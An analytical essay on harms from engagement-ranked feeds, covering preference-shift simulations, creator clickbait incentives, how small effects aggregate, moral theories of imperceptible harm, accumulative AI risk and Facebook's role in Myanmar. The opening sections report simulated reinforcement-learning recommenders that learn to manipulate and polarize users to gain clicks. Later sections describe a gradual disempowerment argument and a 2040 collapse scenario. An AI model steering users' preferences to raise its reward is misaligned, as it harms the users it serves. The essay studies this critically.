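A recommender that plans ahead could have an incentive to change its users, whereas a ranker in a feedback loop may change them without one. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps, so the system can learn to make recommendations that get a poor response now if they lead to better responses later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that such a recommender has an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them respond more strongly. Ordinary engagement metrics don't penalize these shifts, so a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

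Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All the users start with preferences near 130°. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Users also adapt their preferences, weighing their current ones against ones they expect the feed to satisfy better.

Carroll and colleagues trained a short-sighted recommender, one that optimized over a long horizon, and another long-horizon one with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. To measure how far each had shifted preferences, they scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The third set approximates users' preferences without a recommender. The scores below are averages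 over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users' choices gave them no value when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users towards the same spot on the circle, though less strongly, so the shift didn't require planning, but planning made it worse.

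Engagement under the penalty was about 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon system and 8% lower than with the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but I doubt a company would see either figure that way, since Snap has launched a new model for a far smaller gain.

These numbers don't indicate how large the effect is in real life. The researchers chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not every real setting will have that property. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice.

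*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the problem more strictly. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The definition doesn't rely on a theory of what the software intends, but applying it requires knowing what the same training would have produced without that effect, which is possible in a simulation but hard on a real platform.

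Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources: left, centre and right. Each user received 30 recommendations. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on one from either of the other sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule that showing partisans articles from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. They based the rule on studies in which heavy exposure to opposing views made people more polarized.

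The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It identified the user's political side in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. After that, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now wanted even more than before. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, because nothing it showed him changed his preferences. The same strategy appeared with four users who were not included in training.

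A rough calculation shows how this could increase clicks. If the system shows the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 12. Suppose eight right-wing articles would be enough to raise her to the 75% limit. The expected number of clicks would then be 0.8 from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22, for a total of 17.3.

In the actual simulation, the manipulative policy's advantage was less obvious. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could give up the manipulation without losing much. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ten random recommendations would include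 about three from the opposing side and so would polarize users a little by accident.

Neither simulation shows that deployed feeds optimize over long horizons. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's use of reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend toward long-term optimization in a traditionally short-sighted field. But a company can use reinforcement learning with a short horizon, and a long horizon leads to tampering only if changing people's preferences is both possible and profitable. The scoring formulas that X and Instagram have described add up predicted responses to individual posts.

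Live testing may also lead, more slowly, to rankers that make people's habits more compulsive. A version that happens to have this effect may do better in the tests, and the company could keep it without any person or software having planned the effect. This is conjecture, and testing it would require records of the versions a company rejected as well as those it kept.

### What creators make when reach depends on engagement

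The models so far take the supply of posts as given. On a real platform, creators compete to be seen and learn what the ranker rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) describes each piece of content by two numbers, its quality and its use of gaming tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but quality benefits viewers while tricks harm them, and tricks are the cheaper way for creators to gain engagement. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item among those she would rather watch than do something else. A creator earns 1 for being shown, minus the cost of making the content.

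Suppose that an ordinary clip is worth 1 to a viewer. Each unit of quality adds 1 to that value and each unit of tricks subtracts 1, while both add 1 to engagement. Tricks take the creator almost no effort. A creator who puts 2 units of quality into a video can add 3 units of tricks before viewers would rather do something else. The video then scores 5 on engagement and beats an honest one of the same quality, which scores 2, but the viewer gets no benefit from it. If the platform chose at random among acceptable clips, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and the viewer would get an ordinary clip worth 1.

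Immorlica and colleagues analyse the general case by looking for equilibria, in which no creator can do better by changing strategy alone. They prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation. Once creators have adapted, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Ranking by quality is an idealised benchmark, since a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

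The model also predicts that better content tends to contain more tricks, because viewers tolerate more of them in a video that is otherwise good. Immorlica and colleagues found this correlation in a Twitter dataset, but it doesn't show that Twitter's users were worse off than they would have been with random posts.

Making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what people watch. One likely reason is that creators invest in quality partly so that users will tolerate their tricks. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the ranking metric might therefore improve quality, because creators could game it more easily. Most people would expect the opposite, and I wouldn't base a transparency law on this result alone.

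The model assumes that viewers can judge a video perfectly before they watch it, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. Much real clickbait works because people can't do this. Viewers who misjudge a video could end up worse off than if they hadn't watched it, so the model may understate the harm from misleading thumbnails.

Removing engagement from the ranking doesn't fix creators' incentives. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a platform that matches each viewer with the category she likes best. Creators then get their audience whatever they do, so they have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. Requiring content to meet a minimum quality to be shown restores the incentive. Under such a rule, some viewers may get content that isn't worth their attention, but their attention rewards creators for making better content,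 which benefits viewers who care more about quality. A poor experience for one user therefore doesn't prove that the platform makes people worse off overall.

Mass-producing videos could make the competition worse. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that gives each new video a short trial and promotes those with good early figures. Producers can target the trial by polishing the cover and the first three seconds. In this toy model, if the volume of new content triples and all the extra videos are built only to pass the trial, good content makes up only about 7% of the top pool. This is an extreme case, because the figure depends heavily on the assumption that every added video passes.

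Creator incentives also make the effects of engagement ranking harder to measure. If researchers switch one user to a chronological feed, she still chooses among posts that people made to succeed in engagement-ranked feeds, so comparing her with other users would miss the effect of ranking on what creators post.

### Platforms that also optimize retention and satisfaction

A defender of the platforms could object that no company operates the way these models describe. Instagram already takes return visits into account, and many platforms survey their users. If a feed made people miserable, the objection goes, they would leave and the company would notice.

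*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) makes the threat of users leaving part of the recommender's task. The user's type is hidden from the system, and unsatisfactory recommendations may drive her away, so the system has to learn her tastes without taking too many risks. The reward is still engagement, however, and losing a user matters because it ends the engagement.

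A platform that needs users to return must keep its feed above some minimum value to them, but that minimum can be low. In the two-video example, a user who gains 10 from the repair lesson and loses 6 from the celebrity quarrels will keep coming back as long as her average is above zero. The platform can show her the quarrels up to 62.5% of the time before she would rather stay away. At that point she watches for over 9 minutes per video, compared with 5 if she saw only lessons, and gets no net benefit. If all her friends are on the app and she has little else to do, she will put up with even more quarrels.

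The objection is stronger when users differ. People with better alternatives leave first, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign that a platform's content is too moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for this combination. Immorlica and colleagues also suggest that a feed optimized for engagement may lose users in the long run if competitors offer something better. How much this protects users depends on whether such competitors exist.

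Surveys come closer to measuring what people want. Suppose that 90% of viewers would say the repair lesson was worth their time, and 20% would say the same of the quarrels. If the ranker adds the predicted survey answer to the minutes watched, the lesson ranks higher only if a "yes" counts for more than 10 minutes of viewing. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys while giving them too little weight to change the order.

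Surveys produce far less data than clicks do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms, who saw much unrealized potential in non-engagement signals. They also described technical barriers, such as the quantity and quality of the data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a more modest use for surveys, to check whether engagement can be trusted. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, or people say they spend much more time on the app than they want to, the platform should rely on engagement less.

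Surveying users is a good answer to the proxy problem but a weaker one to preference shift, because users respond after the feed has already influenced what they think. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-horizon system performed best when judged by the preferences its users had come to hold, so those users might well have said they were satisfied. User satisfaction also doesn't measure the effects on other people. A man who enjoys a false rumour about his neighbours may sincerely say that the post was worth his time, even if it harmed them.

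## How small effects add up

The formal models show how a feed could leave a single user slightly worse off. How these small effects combine determines whether they harm a society and what kind of study could detect the harm.

### Additive, threshold and interaction patterns

In the additive pattern, many people are each slightly worse off, and the total harm is the sum of their losses. If a billion users each lose two minutes of sleep a night to a feed, together they lose about 33 million hours a night. An experiment that took the feed away from randomly chosen users would find a small difference in average sleep if it had enough participants to distinguish two minutes from chance, even though no participant would look injured.

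Researchers can miss even a large additive effect when they have no unexposed group for comparison. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose imagined a population in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer there would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only susceptibility would differ between them. In a country where everyone uses much the same feed, researchers surveying users might likewise learn who is most vulnerable but miss what the feed does to everyone.

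In the threshold pattern, nothing visible happens until a limit is crossed. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. Taking one extra fish doesn't affect whether the stock can reproduce, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the population crashes. A study of one villager's extra fish would correctly find no effect, and a study of the whole village might find nothing wrong until shortly before the crash.

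When harm begins only past a certain limit, whether the total rises gradually or suddenly depends on whether people share that limit. Suppose each person starts missing work at a different level of late-night viewing. If these levels vary widely, each increase in viewing pushes a few more people past theirs, and the total harm looks additive. A sudden jump requires a common limit, such as a level of distrust at which the losing side stops accepting election results. An experiment on a few thousand users could not move a country across such a limit in either direction, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that the country was safe.

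In the interaction pattern, the harm lies in relations between people, such as trust or shared norms. Suppose two neighbours cooperate only if both are willing to trust, and a feed lowers each person's chance of being willing from 90% to 85%. If their willingness is independent, the chance that they cooperate falls from 81% to about 72%. Researchers who remove the feed from one member of each pair would see cooperation recover only to 76.5%, just under half of the loss. In a committee of five that needs everyone's trust, removing the feed from one member would recover less than a fifth of the loss. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to change the feed for entire groups or compare places where the feed arrived at different times.

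### A small shift in a large population

Rose is best known for arguing that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per thousand births of having a child with Down's syndrome, but they had so many of the babies overall that they accounted for half the cases. Mothers of 40 and over, whose risk was far higher, accounted for 13%.

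Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes how a measure can greatly benefit a population but be of only marginal use to any individual in it. By the same reasoning, a harmful exposure can be minor for each person but serious for a health service.

If scores on a trait such as anxiety follow a normal distribution, about 2.28% of people score more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. If something then raises everyone's score by 0.05 SD, the share above that original threshold rises to about 2.56%. In a population of 2 billion, about 5.7 million more people would be above the threshold.

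The calculation assumes that the exposure causes the shift, not that anxious people use feeds more. It also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, so the spread of scores does not change. Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian question this second assumption in *The Idea of Uniform Change* and describe it as central to Rose's approach. The next table shows how much the result depends on it. In every row except the first and last, the average rises by 0.05 SD.

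| What changes | Share above the old 2 SD line | Extra people among 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28% | 0 |
| Everyone rises by 0.05 SD | 2.56% | 5.7 million |
| A random 5% of people rise by 1 SD | 2.95% | 13.6 million |
| 5% of people rise by 1 SD, all from below the mean | 2.28% | 0 |
| The mean rises by 0.05 SD and the spread narrows by 2.5% | 2.28% | 0 |
| The mean stays the same and the spread widens by 2.5% | 2.55% | 5.5 million |

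So an average effect of 0.05 SD could mean no extra people above the line or more than 13 million. An average effect of zero could still mean more than 5 million extra people above it. If a study reports only averages, readers can't tell which of these cases occurred.

Even when the assumptions hold, the figure of 5.7 million is easy to misread. With a uniform shift, everyone who crosses the cutoff started within 0.05 SD of it and is only slightly more anxious than before. The count measures something important if the cutoff marks a real change, such as the point at which people can no longer work. If a researcher chose the cutoff for convenience, the count makes a slight worsening look like serious harm to millions of people.

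### Whether small effects accumulate or fade

A shift of 0.05 SD is tiny by the usual standards of psychology. Psychologists often express effects as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A difference of 0.05 SD between two groups of equal size corresponds to an r of about .025. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, describe even an r of .05 as very small for explaining a single event, but argue that it can matter before long if the event keeps happening.

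Their main example comes from the psychologist Robert Abelson. In 1985 he calculated that a professional baseball player's batting skill has a correlation of only about .056 with success in one turn at bat. But a typical player gets about 550 turns in a season, enough for skill to separate winning teams from losing ones. If luck on each turn is independent of luck on the others, the correlation between skill and average success over n turns is

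R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

which comes to about .80 for a season. Skill contributes no more to the last turn than to the first. The correlation rises because good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

Funder and Ozer apply this to everyday life. If an agreeable student has a slightly better chance of success in each social encounter, and has 20 encounters a day, she will have had 550 of them in less than a month. They accept that some effects level off or reverse, since people get used to repeated stimuli and recover from stress. But they add that consequences can build up even when the effect doesn't. Someone who comes home tired from a job she dislikes may recover by morning, yet a slightly higher daily chance of quarrelling with her husband could still damage the marriage over two years.

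Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow made a similar case in 2021, calling small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues warn that psychologists may now accept small effects as habitually as they once dismissed them. They counted 48 citations of the paper by Götz and colleagues, 31 of which used it to defend the importance of some effect. None of the citing articles considered arguments against the importance of the effect it had observed. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) likewise ask for evidence and falsifiable reasoning instead of assertion.

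Anvari and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a small effect matters should name what would amplify it and explain why opposing forces wouldn't cancel it. Effects can grow through repetition or spread from one person to another. In an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, for example, messages about voting also influenced the recipients' close friends. But people may also get used to an influence, resist it, or return to a stable level of well-being after their circumstances change. More exposure may also add very little. In a street experiment from the 1960s, five people staring up at an empty sky got passers-by to look up almost as effectively as fifteen did.

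*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind Abelson's baseball example are restrictive and unlikely to hold in psychological research, and that small departures from them can greatly change the long-term result. According to the paper, an effect can be smaller in the long run than on a single occasion even if nobody habituates.

Small effects add up much less when some of the other influences on the outcome are stable. Suppose that access to a certain feed has a correlation of .056 with a person's mood on one evening, and that 30% of the remaining variation in mood comes from stable differences between people, such as temperament or job. These differences do not cancel out over time as luck does. Under the same formula, the correlation over 550 evenings rises only to about .10, compared with about .80 in the baseball case.

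Critics of feeds cannot estimate total harm simply by multiplying a small effect by the number of days or users. Lost minutes of sleep add up, but their effect on health may not grow in proportion. Anger at a political post may fade within the hour, or it may lead to a quarrel that ends a friendship. A measurement taken after one evening cannot show which happens.

### Whether imperceptible contributions are wrong

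A company might accept that small effects add up and still argue that it wronged no one because no single recommendation made a noticeable difference. In 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence by imagining 100 bandits who steal the lunches of 100 villagers, each of whom has a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has clearly harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has made a perceptible difference to any of them. Glover proposed that each bandit is then responsible for a fraction of the detectable harm.

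Derek Parfit adapted the bean example to pain in two cases, which McMahan (2021) retells in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. In the first, a thousand Traditional Torturers each give their own victim a thousand electric shocks that are imperceptible individually but agonizing together. In the second, a thousand Harmless Torturers cause the same agony by each giving one imperceptible shock to every victim. Parfit thought both groups act equally wrongly and offered two explanations. A person's pain may get worse without her noticing, in which case each Harmless Torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people. Or perhaps no Harmless Torturer harms anyone individually, but each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering.

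Kagan looks for an answer that depends on the consequences of individual acts. He considers thousands of factories whose smokestacks scatter poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. If we divided the total harm equally among the owners, much as Glover suggested, we would have to condemn them all. But Kagan objects that an owner's share of the total has no particular connection to the difference his own factory made.

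Kagan argues that some acts must make a difference, although nobody knows which ones. Suppose a shop orders another crate of 20 chickens each time it sells 20. A customer who buys a chicken has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering an order for 20, so on average her purchase leads to one more chicken. Kagan extends this to a series of a thousand shocks, each of which seems to add no noticeable pain. If no single shock made the victim feel worse, the series could not turn comfort into agony, so at least one shock must make the victim feel worse. Every shock therefore has a chance of causing harm.

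Julia Nefsky replied that this doesn't follow. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Pain might be similarly vague, with no particular shock at which the victim starts to feel worse. On Nefsky's own account, a person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as a voter may help elect a candidate who wins by thousands of votes. On that view, someone can have a reason not to contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway.

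### One operator behind all the effects

Much of this puzzle disappears when one company causes all the small effects. A Harmless Torturer can argue that his victims would suffer just as much if he stayed at home, but a company that ranks every post in its feed can't argue this about the feed as a whole, because changing the ranking weights changes all the recommendations at once. If these recommendations together cause a large harm, the company's decision makes a large difference, and Kagan's argument about triggers isn't needed to show that it does.

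A company may resemble a Traditional Torturer in how it treats a single user. The same ranker can show her hundreds of recommendations a day, and if together they seriously injure her, it hardly matters that she could not have noticed the effect of any one of them.

The harder case is a feed that does only a little harm to each user in total. McMahan imagines a thousand people he calls Inflictors, who each give a barely perceptible shock to a different thousand victims. A million people feel a trivial pain and nobody suffers agony. McMahan argues that an Inflictor's act is less seriously wrong than a Harmless Torturer's, and he finds this hard to deny even if each Inflictor has five times as many victims. In his view, how wrong an act is therefore depends on how badly off the victims end up, including harm from other sources, as well as on the total amount of pain.

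When a feed raises everyone's anxiety by 0.05 SD, most users remain close to average, and the company resembles an Inflictor with a billion victims. But some users were already severely anxious because of illness, debt or other misfortunes. McMahan holds that knowingly adding a small pain to someone's agony is just as wrong whether other torturers or insect bites cause the rest. By that reasoning, the feed does its gravest harm to people who were already suffering, although it raises their anxiety no more than anyone else's.

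The comparison is limited, partly because McMahan's torturers act knowingly and intentionally, while a company may not know how its feed affects users' anxiety. But platforms can detect and act on tiny changes in viewing time, so a company's ignorance may partly reflect what it chose to measure. Feeds also give people news, jokes and contact with friends, whereas torture gives its victims nothing, so any assessment of the harm has to weigh it against these benefits.

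Competition brings back part of the original puzzle. If a user divides her evening among four similar apps, each company can argue that if it changed its ranking, she would spend the time on the other three. If that is true, one company's reform might achieve little, and a rule that binds all four would have more effect.

### From eroded resilience to collapse

Small effects might also combine across many technologies. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly in the decisive case. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this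 to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

The hypothesis combines all three patterns. In it, disruptions build up in the economy, politics and the military and worsen one another until society crosses a threshold. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a story set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic upheaval and rights violations. Recommender systems contribute to the manipulation by adapting to how people respond. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrust hampers attempts to restore order. Governments preoccupied with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

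Much of the early part of Kasirzadeh's argument is plausible, since distrust does make a crisis harder to manage. The weakest step is the one from eroded resilience to unrecoverable collapse. She leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work and acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback involved. Without an estimate of the thresholds, years of stability could mean that society is resilient or that it is close to a threshold. She calls for monitoring to find early warning signs, but this also requires some idea of which level of distrust or instability is dangerous.

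She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Connections also let countries share vaccines, money and equipment. In the 2040 story, a disaster on three continents triggers the collapse, so it is unclear how much of the collapse the earlier erosion explains.

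Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. The case against exempting narrow systems holds even if the harm is smaller than that, since a lasting loss of trust within one country would already harm a society.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. If AI replaces that work, people could lose influence gradually, without a sudden collapse, while the economy appears to thrive. Recommenders play only a small part in this argument, which depends mainly on AI that can do most human jobs. But one step in it already applies to feeds. Where a market rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue them more effectively than people would have.

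## Investigations of mass violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Critics of feeds cite Myanmar more than any other country. Hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread widely on Facebook in the years before 2017, when the army killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Several teams of investigators have since found good evidence that Facebook helped that hatred spread. Much less of their evidence concerns how Facebook ranked posts, and the argument against exempting narrow systems depends on ranking.

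### A country that came online through Facebook

A military junta ruled Myanmar from 1962 to 2011 and censored every kind of publication. The nominally civilian government that replaced it reformed the telephone market, and prices collapsed. A SIM card cost nearly $1,000 in the early 2010s and just over $1 in early 2014, according to Schissler's *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), which draws on five years of work in the country. Within a year, nearly 60% of the population owned a mobile phone.

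Most of the newcomers used Facebook. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) gives estimates of 10 million Facebook users in Myanmar in 2016 and 20 million in 2018. Estimates of the share of phone owners who actively used it range from 35% to 85%. Smartphones generally came with the app, and shopkeepers often set up a profile for the buyer. From July 2016, Facebook and a state telecommunications agency let people use basic versions of the site without paying for data. People read the news there, looked up businesses and bought goods, and the government used it for official announcements, which made Facebook seem reliable. Messaging apps such as Viber were also popular, but Schissler notes that few people used Twitter or Instagram.

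Other sources of news usually give a country's public debate some slack, in Perrow's sense. In Myanmar, someone who doubted a rumour on Facebook would often have had to use Facebook to check it. Readers could not rely on state newspapers to correct rumours about the Rohingya, since one of those papers ran an opinion piece in November 2016 that called them "human fleas". An analyst would therefore have had better grounds for calling public debate tightly coupled in Myanmar than in most countries.

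### Warnings, killings and admissions

Persecution of the Rohingya began long before mobile internet arrived in Myanmar. In 2012, several waves of violence broke out in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, between Buddhist civilians, sometimes supported by the security forces, and Rohingya and other Muslims. The violence killed many people and destroyed thousands of homes. By 2017, about 127,000 people, mainly Rohingya, were living in camps they could not leave without permission. Amnesty International puts internet use in 2011 at 0.23% of the population, so few of the attackers in 2012 can have been using social media feeds.

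As internet use spread in Myanmar, Buddhist nationalists moved online too. The best-known group was Ma Ba Tha, the Association for the Protection of Race and Religion. C4ADS (2016), a research organisation in Washington, examined 100 social media accounts belonging to its monks and to other people who spread hate speech. It described a sophisticated campaign that combined already common prejudices into one coherent story with mass appeal.

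In November 2013, the journalist Aela Callan warned a Facebook vice president about hate speech and fake pages in Myanmar, according to the American advocacy group Media Matters. In July 2014, a post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in the city of Mandalay. It went viral, and deadly violence between Buddhists and Muslims followed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. Around then, Facebook staff admitted that the company had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. Activists continued to contact the company until 2017, and some travelled to its headquarters in California to warn that it risked contributing to genocide.

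On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked military and security posts in northern Rakhine State, and its fighters massacred Hindu villagers. The army responded with what it called "clearance operations", which targeted the whole Rohingya population of the area. Soldiers killed thousands of people, raped women and girls and burned hundreds of villages, often with the help of local vigilantes. More than 702,000 people fled to Bangladesh, over 80% of the Rohingya who had lived in northern Rakhine. On 1 September, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his Facebook page that Myanmar had "no Rohingya race".

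Facebook banned him a year later, on the day UN investigators published their main conclusions. CyberScoop reported that the ban also covered the army's television network and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers. *The Role of Social Media is Significant* (Opinio Juris, 2018) records the company's admission that it had been "too slow to act". In November 2018, Facebook conceded in Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) that before that year it had not been "doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The company admitted to policing its users too slowly but did not concede that its own ranking had promoted their posts.

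### What the UN Mission concluded

The UN Human Rights Council set up its Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in March 2017, before the worst of the violence. Three experts from Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Australia led it. Myanmar's government refused to cooperate and never let them in, so they and their team worked from outside the country. The team interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses and checked their accounts against satellite images, documents, photographs and videos.

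The UN's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) blames the security forces, especially the army, for most of the crimes. It recommends that an international tribunal investigate and prosecute named generals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

The Mission called the role of social media "significant". It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate in Myanmar, where for most users Facebook was the internet. It found the company's response slow and ineffective. It had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tension and helped to create a climate in which people were more receptive to calls for violence. It also documented incidents in which violence followed viral posts.

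Journalists often quote a stronger phrase, the "determining role" of social media. The Mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, used it in March 2018 while presenting interim results, as Time reported. In its final report that September, the Mission recommended an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence, which suggests that its members did not think they had already measured the effect.

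They also lacked the data to do so. The Mission could read posts and count shares and comments, but Facebook did not give it the figures it had requested on hate speech in Myanmar, according to Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018). One post the Mission studied called a human rights defender a national traitor for allegedly cooperating with the Mission. Users shared the post over 1,000 times, and commenters called for the man's death. Members of the Mission repeatedly reported it to Facebook, with little success. Their experience is direct evidence of poor moderation, but it doesn't show how many people saw the post because a ranker had placed it near the top of their feeds.

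### Linked to the harm, or contributing to it

Two later inquiries applied the same standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, to Facebook and reached opposite conclusions. Under the Principles, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or merely be linked to it through its products, services or business partners. A company that causes or contributes to a harm has a responsibility to provide a remedy to the victims. One that is only linked to the harm must still act, for instance by using its influence over the people responsible.

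Facebook commissioned and paid for the earlier inquiry, which the non-profit consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) carried out from May to September 2018. BSR kept editorial control. For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 activists, officials, businesspeople and others who might be affected, read company documents and interviewed employees. BSR stressed that the assessment was not an audit or a fact-finding mission into past violations.

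BSR said people were already using Facebook to incite violence and thought it highly likely that they would continue. But it concluded that Facebook "does not cause or contribute to these risks via its own actions" and was directly linked to them through users who broke its rules. It added that nobody fully understood the relationship between posts and violence. It also cautioned against overestimating Facebook's link to the violations, because the state has the main duty to protect human rights.

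Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, complained in 2018 that BSR's assessment looked to the future and barely examined what had already happened. The criticism is fair, and it limits what anyone can infer from BSR's verdict, because BSR never tried to work out what Facebook's software did in 2017. But Opinio Juris was wrong to claim that BSR ignored the possibility of a direct link, since BSR chose that category.

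Amnesty International conducted its inquiry four years later with better material. It used internal company documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, interviewed Rohingya refugees by video, and wrote to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Amnesty concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the violations. In its analysis, the algorithms contributed directly to the spread of hatred by amplifying it, and indirectly to the killings and expulsions by enabling and encouraging the army's actions.

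BSR and Amnesty disagree largely about what counts as Facebook's own conduct. In BSR's reasoning about security, users do the posting, and Facebook finds and removes posts that break the rules. Amnesty also counts choosing which posts to show people as Facebook's conduct. Amnesty has the better argument on this point of principle. If a ranker shows a death threat to ten thousand people who would otherwise not have seen it, the company has helped spread the threat, whoever wrote it.

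Amnesty's case is weaker on whether the ranker boosted anti-Rohingya posts on a large scale in Myanmar. The internal documents it quotes describe how Facebook's systems behave in general. In 2016, for example, company researchers wrote that Facebook's recommendations "grow the problem" of extremism. Several of the strongest passages date from 2019. The documents make it plausible that ranking boosted anti-Rohingya posts too, but they don't measure how much it did so in Burmese-language feeds in 2017.

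Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred. Meta replied that it had invested heavily in Myanmar since then, and declined to discuss the earlier period because of the lawsuits against it.

### The army's covert pages

Investigators have documented the army's part in far more detail. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) is a UN body that collects evidence for future prosecutions. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines what 43 Facebook pages posted between July and December 2017, a period that starts 55 days before the attacks of 25 August. Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, 37 for hiding who was behind them and six for involvement in human rights violations. The company preserved the data and announced in 2020 that it had begun sharing data with the IIMM.

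The analysts looked for signs of common control and found that many of the pages had the same creators, administrators or editors. People often posted to different pages from the same IP addresses, and the same material appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. The IIMM concluded that the pages formed one network with clear ties to the army, and that the army was promoting hatred of the Rohingya while its soldiers were attacking them. Rohingya Vision, a Rohingya news outlet, put the number of hateful posts at over 10,000 and reported that one drew more than 200 comments inciting violence, including calls to shoot Rohingya.

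Some of the army's audience did not know they were reading propaganda. CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre's database, describes troll accounts and popular pages about Burmese celebrities that the campaign reportedly used to post inflammatory material. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes a network of pages and accounts that Facebook traced to members of the Myanmar Police Force and removed in April 2020.

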